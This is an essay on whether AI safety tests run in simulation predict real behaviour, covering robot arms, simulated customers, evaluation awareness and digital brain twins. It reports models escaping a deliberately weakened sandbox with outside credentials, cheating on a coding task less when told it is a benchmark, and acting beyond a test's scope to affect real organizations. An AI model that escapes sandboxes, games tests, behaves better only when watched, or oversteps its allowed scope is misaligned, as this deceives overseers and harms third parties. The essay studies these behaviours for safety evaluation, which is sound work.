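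Some useful systems have to act without approval because people are too slow. A car's airbag, for example, has to inflate within a few hundredths of a second of a crash. But an airbag can do only one thing, and its engineers have tested it many times. Full autonomy in Mitchell and colleagues' sense would be more like letting the airbag rewrite its own rule for when to inflate.

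## Whether safe behaviour in a simulation predicts safe behaviour outside it

Engineers learn a lot from crashing a car into a concrete block with a dummy in the driver's seat. The block stops the car much as a real collision would, the dummy moves much as a person would, and the airbag has no way to detect that the crash is a test. Simulation makes such tests very cheap. But a simulator may leave out the cause of the harm, simulated people may not behave like real ones, and some AI systems can detect that they are being tested.

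### Robots that break more rules in the real world

*MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 200 household tasks for a robot arm, with safety rules that are separate from the goal. For example, a robot may open a drawer but break a rule by knocking over an object in the way. In the simulator, a program checks the rules at every step.

Controllers trained on these tasks broke a rule in 6 to 21% of their successful runs. Untrained controllers looked safe in about 80% of runs, but in at least half of those runs they never touched anything they were supposed to handle. When they did touch something, they broke a rule in 30 to 54% of runs.

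The team then ran three trained controllers on a physical arm, in versions of two simulated scenes. Some runs used the usual scene, and others changed the target object's appearance or moved the objects. Adding up the results for the three controllers gives these totals:

| Scene | Simulated runs that broke a rule | Physical runs that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Clutter, usual | 0 of 90 | 4 of 90 |
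| Clutter, changed | 0 of 90 | 53 of 90 |
| Drawer, usual | 27 of 90 | 29 of 90 |
| Drawer, changed | 19 of 90 | 37 of 90 |

In the cluttered scenes, no rule-breaking occurred in the 180 simulated runs. If those runs had been a fair sample of reality, they would have put the rate of rule-breaking below about 1.7% with 95% confidence, but the physical rate was 32%. More simulated runs would have increased an engineer's confidence in the low estimate without correcting it.

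The simulator predicted success much better than it predicted rule-breaking. Across the twelve combinations of controller and scene, the correlation between simulated and physical rates was 0.91 for completing the task and 0.88 for completing it safely, but only 0.09 for breaking a rule. Safe completion is a limited measure of safety, because a robot that gives up and a robot that smashes something both count as failures. In the changed drawer scene, the simulator's ranking of the controllers by rule-breaking was the reverse of the physical one. The controller with the fewest violations in simulation (4 of 30) had the most on the physical arm (19 of 30).

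Peng and colleagues matched the scenes only approximately, and the robot's operator scored the physical runs by eye. Strict scoring could explain some of the difference between the simulated and physical results, but it doesn't easily explain why violations in the cluttered physical scene rose from 4 to 53 when the objects changed, while the simulator still showed none.

### Simulated customers

Developers often test customer-service agents on simulated customers, which are language models told to play the part. In τ-bench, a widely used test, the agent changes flights or handles shop orders, and a program checks whether the final database is correct.

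*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's performance when 451 people and 31 simulators played the same customers in the same 165 tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Tests with the simulator that gave the highest success rate therefore underestimated the agent's failure rate with people by nearly two fifths.

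Differences in the transcripts may explain this. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of messages from a simulator based on GPT-4o. The simulator was polite in 49% of its messages, while people were polite in 15% of theirs. Simulators also tended to give the order number and other details at the start, and to stay calm and try another approach when the agent made a mistake. A real customer might write "I need help with a return" and get angry when the agent asks for the same thing twice.

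More capable models weren't reliably better at simulating customers. When the researchers told one simulator how people differ from simulators, some features of its behaviour became more human, but it resembled people less overall.

Simulated customers can also make an agent look worse than it is. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the shopping tasks. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had failed every time with a simulated customer, it succeeded 31% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded only 39% of the time with them.

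Part of the first difference may be luck. The team chose the hardest tasks because the agent had failed all five simulated attempts, but an agent that succeeds at a task 30% of the time would fail five times in a row about 17% of the time. Luck can't explain the differences between groups of people, though. The agent succeeded in 51% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English but 39% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and results with simulated customers also predicted results for the second group less accurately.

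Both studies measured whether the agent did its job, so their relevance to safety is indirect. Suppose an agent refuses improper refunds at first but gives in half the time when a customer keeps insisting. If 5% of real customers insist, it will pay improper refunds in 2.5% of conversations. If simulated customers always accept the first refusal, the rate in simulation will be zero.

The automatic scoring adds another source of error. Zhou and colleagues found that people judged 71% of the program's "failed" conversations to be successful, and a third of its "successful" ones to be failures or only partial successes. If a safety test measures the wrong thing, replacing the simulated customer with a person would not fix it.

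### Models that recognize a test

A language model may behave differently when it works out that it's being tested. Researchers call the ability to recognize a test "evaluation awareness." In mid-2025, The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* described a study that asked nine models to sort 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools. The models also guessed "test" too often, so a model may sometimes mistake real use for a test.

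A model's output doesn't always show whether it has identified a prompt as a possible test, so researchers also examine its internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple formula applied to this activity could partly separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied. This doesn't show that the models identified the prompts as tests, because the formula might be picking up differences in the prompts' style.

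Anthropic reported a more direct measure for Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026. An investigator examined the model's internal activity during simulated conversations, and a judge scored whether a belief that it was being tested had affected a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema reasonably objects that these figures don't show how much the behaviour changed or in which direction.

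Good test results are harder to interpret if a model can tell it is being tested. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs) and gave them tasks that mostly couldn't be solved without escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The decline could mean that the newer models are safer or that they are better at noticing the test.

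Recognition alone probably doesn't explain the fall. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had nearly the same awareness scores, yet Opus 5.5 left the sandbox in only 3.3% of scenarios. The comparison is rough because the awareness scores came from other tests.

An experiment on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also suggests that good behaviour in tests comes partly from real improvement and partly from recognising the test. The model showed awareness of being tested about 13% of the time, and usually behaved better than normal afterwards. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes how researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this suspicion. Misbehaviour then rose in some cases, but the model still behaved at least as well as its predecessors. Anthropic suspected that noticing a test reminds the model of its principles. Even if that is right, the results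 are too favourable, because the model doesn't get that reminder outside tests.

There is also evidence of a larger effect in Claude Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a programming task with a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

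The true effect could be even larger, because Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test in some of the runs without the extra line. If it did so in a fraction $a$ of them, and suspicion has the same effect as being told, its cheating rate $u$ when it suspects nothing satisfies

$$0.34 = 0.07\,a + (1-a)\,u$$

With $a$ at one half, $u$ is 61%, about the same as the older model's rate. But the post calls its results very tentative, and they come from one artificial task. The extra line may also have signalled that shortcuts were unwelcome, and a newer model may be better at responding to such signals.

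Other findings suggest that recognizing a test has only a small effect on a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were in a test behaved much as they otherwise would. The effect seems to vary between models and tasks, so it needs to be measured for each one. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the test.

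### Why a simulated fly is easier to test

Eon's simulated fly has no representation of a laboratory, an engineer or a world outside the program, so it can't suspect that it is being tested. If it stops to groom when dust lands on it, an engineer doesn't have to consider whether it is grooming to influence the result of a test.

A controller with no concept of a test can still behave differently outside the simulator, for example because its training images never included glare on a camera lens. Engineers can test the effect of glare by adding it to the simulated images. With a language model, making the test more realistic also changes what the model infers about its situation, so it is harder to tell which change affected its behaviour. Its training data may also include published descriptions of similar tests.

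The fly is easy to test mainly because it is simple. A language model on a computer with no outside connection would still know what tests are, because it learned about them in training. But a system that can't represent an examiner also can't represent a promise, a rule or another person's interests, so most of what people want to know about the safety of advanced AI can't be studied in the fly.

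### Copying what makes brains safe

Mineault and colleagues hope that more complicated simulated brains could help. People are the only known agents with general intelligence, and they often cooperate, explore without getting themselves killed and understand what others mean. They propose in their survey that an embodied digital twin, trained on recordings of brain activity and behaviour, might reproduce the properties that make the original safe.

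The proposal assumes that the recordings contain whatever produces the safe behaviour, and that the model learns this rather than a shortcut. It also assumes that the simulated body sends the twin the right signals, and that the twin keeps behaving like the original in situations nobody recorded. Engineers must then either use the twin itself as an AI system or find the useful part and transfer it to another one.

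Since the survey appeared in November 2024, researchers have built a model rat with a spinal circuit, a zebrafish circuit that works in a river, and model flies that connect a brain map to a body. The virtual rodent, whose network predicts activity in real rats' brains, came slightly earlier. These projects are advances in the early steps, but the behaviours they produce are walking, swimming, grooming and feeding. None of them tested whether anything like caution or cooperation carries over from a brain to a machine.

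The main doubt is that researchers may match behaviour without matching the mechanism that produces it. The digital sphinx walked like a fly even though it had a worm's connectome, and safe behaviour could be just as easy to imitate. Suppose two people always return lost wallets in a shop with security cameras, one because they care about the owner and the other because they fear the police. A twin trained on either person's behaviour in the shop could learn either motive, and the difference would appear only when someone dropped a wallet where there was no camera.

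Training on brain activity as well as behaviour should help, because the two people's brains presumably differ even in the shop. This is the proposal's best answer to the doubt, but it works only if the recordings cover the relevant parts of the brain in enough detail and the twin uses that information instead of just predicting it alongside the behaviour. Mineault and colleagues warn that a replica may behave in unintended ways if it gets physical details wrong or receives different inputs. They recommend copying selected properties of the brain, not whole minds, because people wage war and are easy to manipulate.

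As an early test, researchers could train a twin on a rat's brain activity and behaviour in safe surroundings, then check whether the twin predicts how cautiously the same rat approaches something new. If the twin failed, there would be little reason to expect a human twin to preserve something as complicated as honesty.

### What makes a simulated result more believable

The most direct check on a simulator is to repeat some of its tests in the real world. Let $s$ be a simulated score and $r$ a real one. If engineers run $N$ simulations and also make $n$ paired trials, each with a real run and a matching simulated one, they can estimate the real average as

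$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - s_i)$$

The second term corrects the simulator's average error. If a robot succeeds in 78% of the simulations, but in the paired trials it succeeds 80% of the time in simulation and 65% in reality, the estimate is 63%.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines real and simulated trials in this way, with 60 paired trials and up to 700 more simulations in one experiment. The average correlation between paired scores was 0.59. In theory, the best version of the correction reduces the variance of the estimate by up to the square of the correlation, here about 35%, so 60 paired trials can give an estimate as precise as one from about 92 real trials alone. A correlation of 0.09, like the one for rule-breaking in the robot-arm study, would reduce the variance by less than 1%.

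Building the test from real situations can raise the correlation. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) matched the simulated objects' starting positions and camera views to a physical setup, and found a correlation of at least 0.897 between simulated and real success on each of three tasks. But the robot-arm simulator also predicted success well, so this result doesn't show that closer matching would have revealed the broken rules.

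Language model tests based on real conversations should contain fewer of the clues, such as odd formatting and made-up web pages, that models use to recognize tests. They should also include the short, vague and angry messages that simulated customers leave out. But a recorded customer can't answer a new question from the agent, so someone has to continue the conversation. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents still rank in the same order.

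In staged deployment, a developer releases a model to a limited group of users first, as a further test. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to cybersecurity firms, and thezvi's *Claude Mythos* predicted that wider access would depend on how that went. But a small first stage can miss rare problems. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 uses, there is less than a 10% chance of seeing it in 1,000 uses and about a 95% chance in 30,000. These figures also assume that the first users resemble later ones, and security experts probably don't resemble later users.

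Developers can also compare their predictions with what happens later, as Anthropic had reason to do after an incident during a 2026 test. The UK AI Security Institute had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its cybersecurity safeguards were turned off. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organizations. In its September system card for the next version, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

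Revising the estimate was right, but a phrase like "very low" is hard to check. If the prediction were "fewer than one unauthorized action in 10,000 tasks", outsiders could count the incidents and see whether the tests had underestimated the risk.

The institute no longer enables internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests. This protects outsiders, but it also makes the tests less like the ordinary use they are meant to predict, where many agents have internet access.
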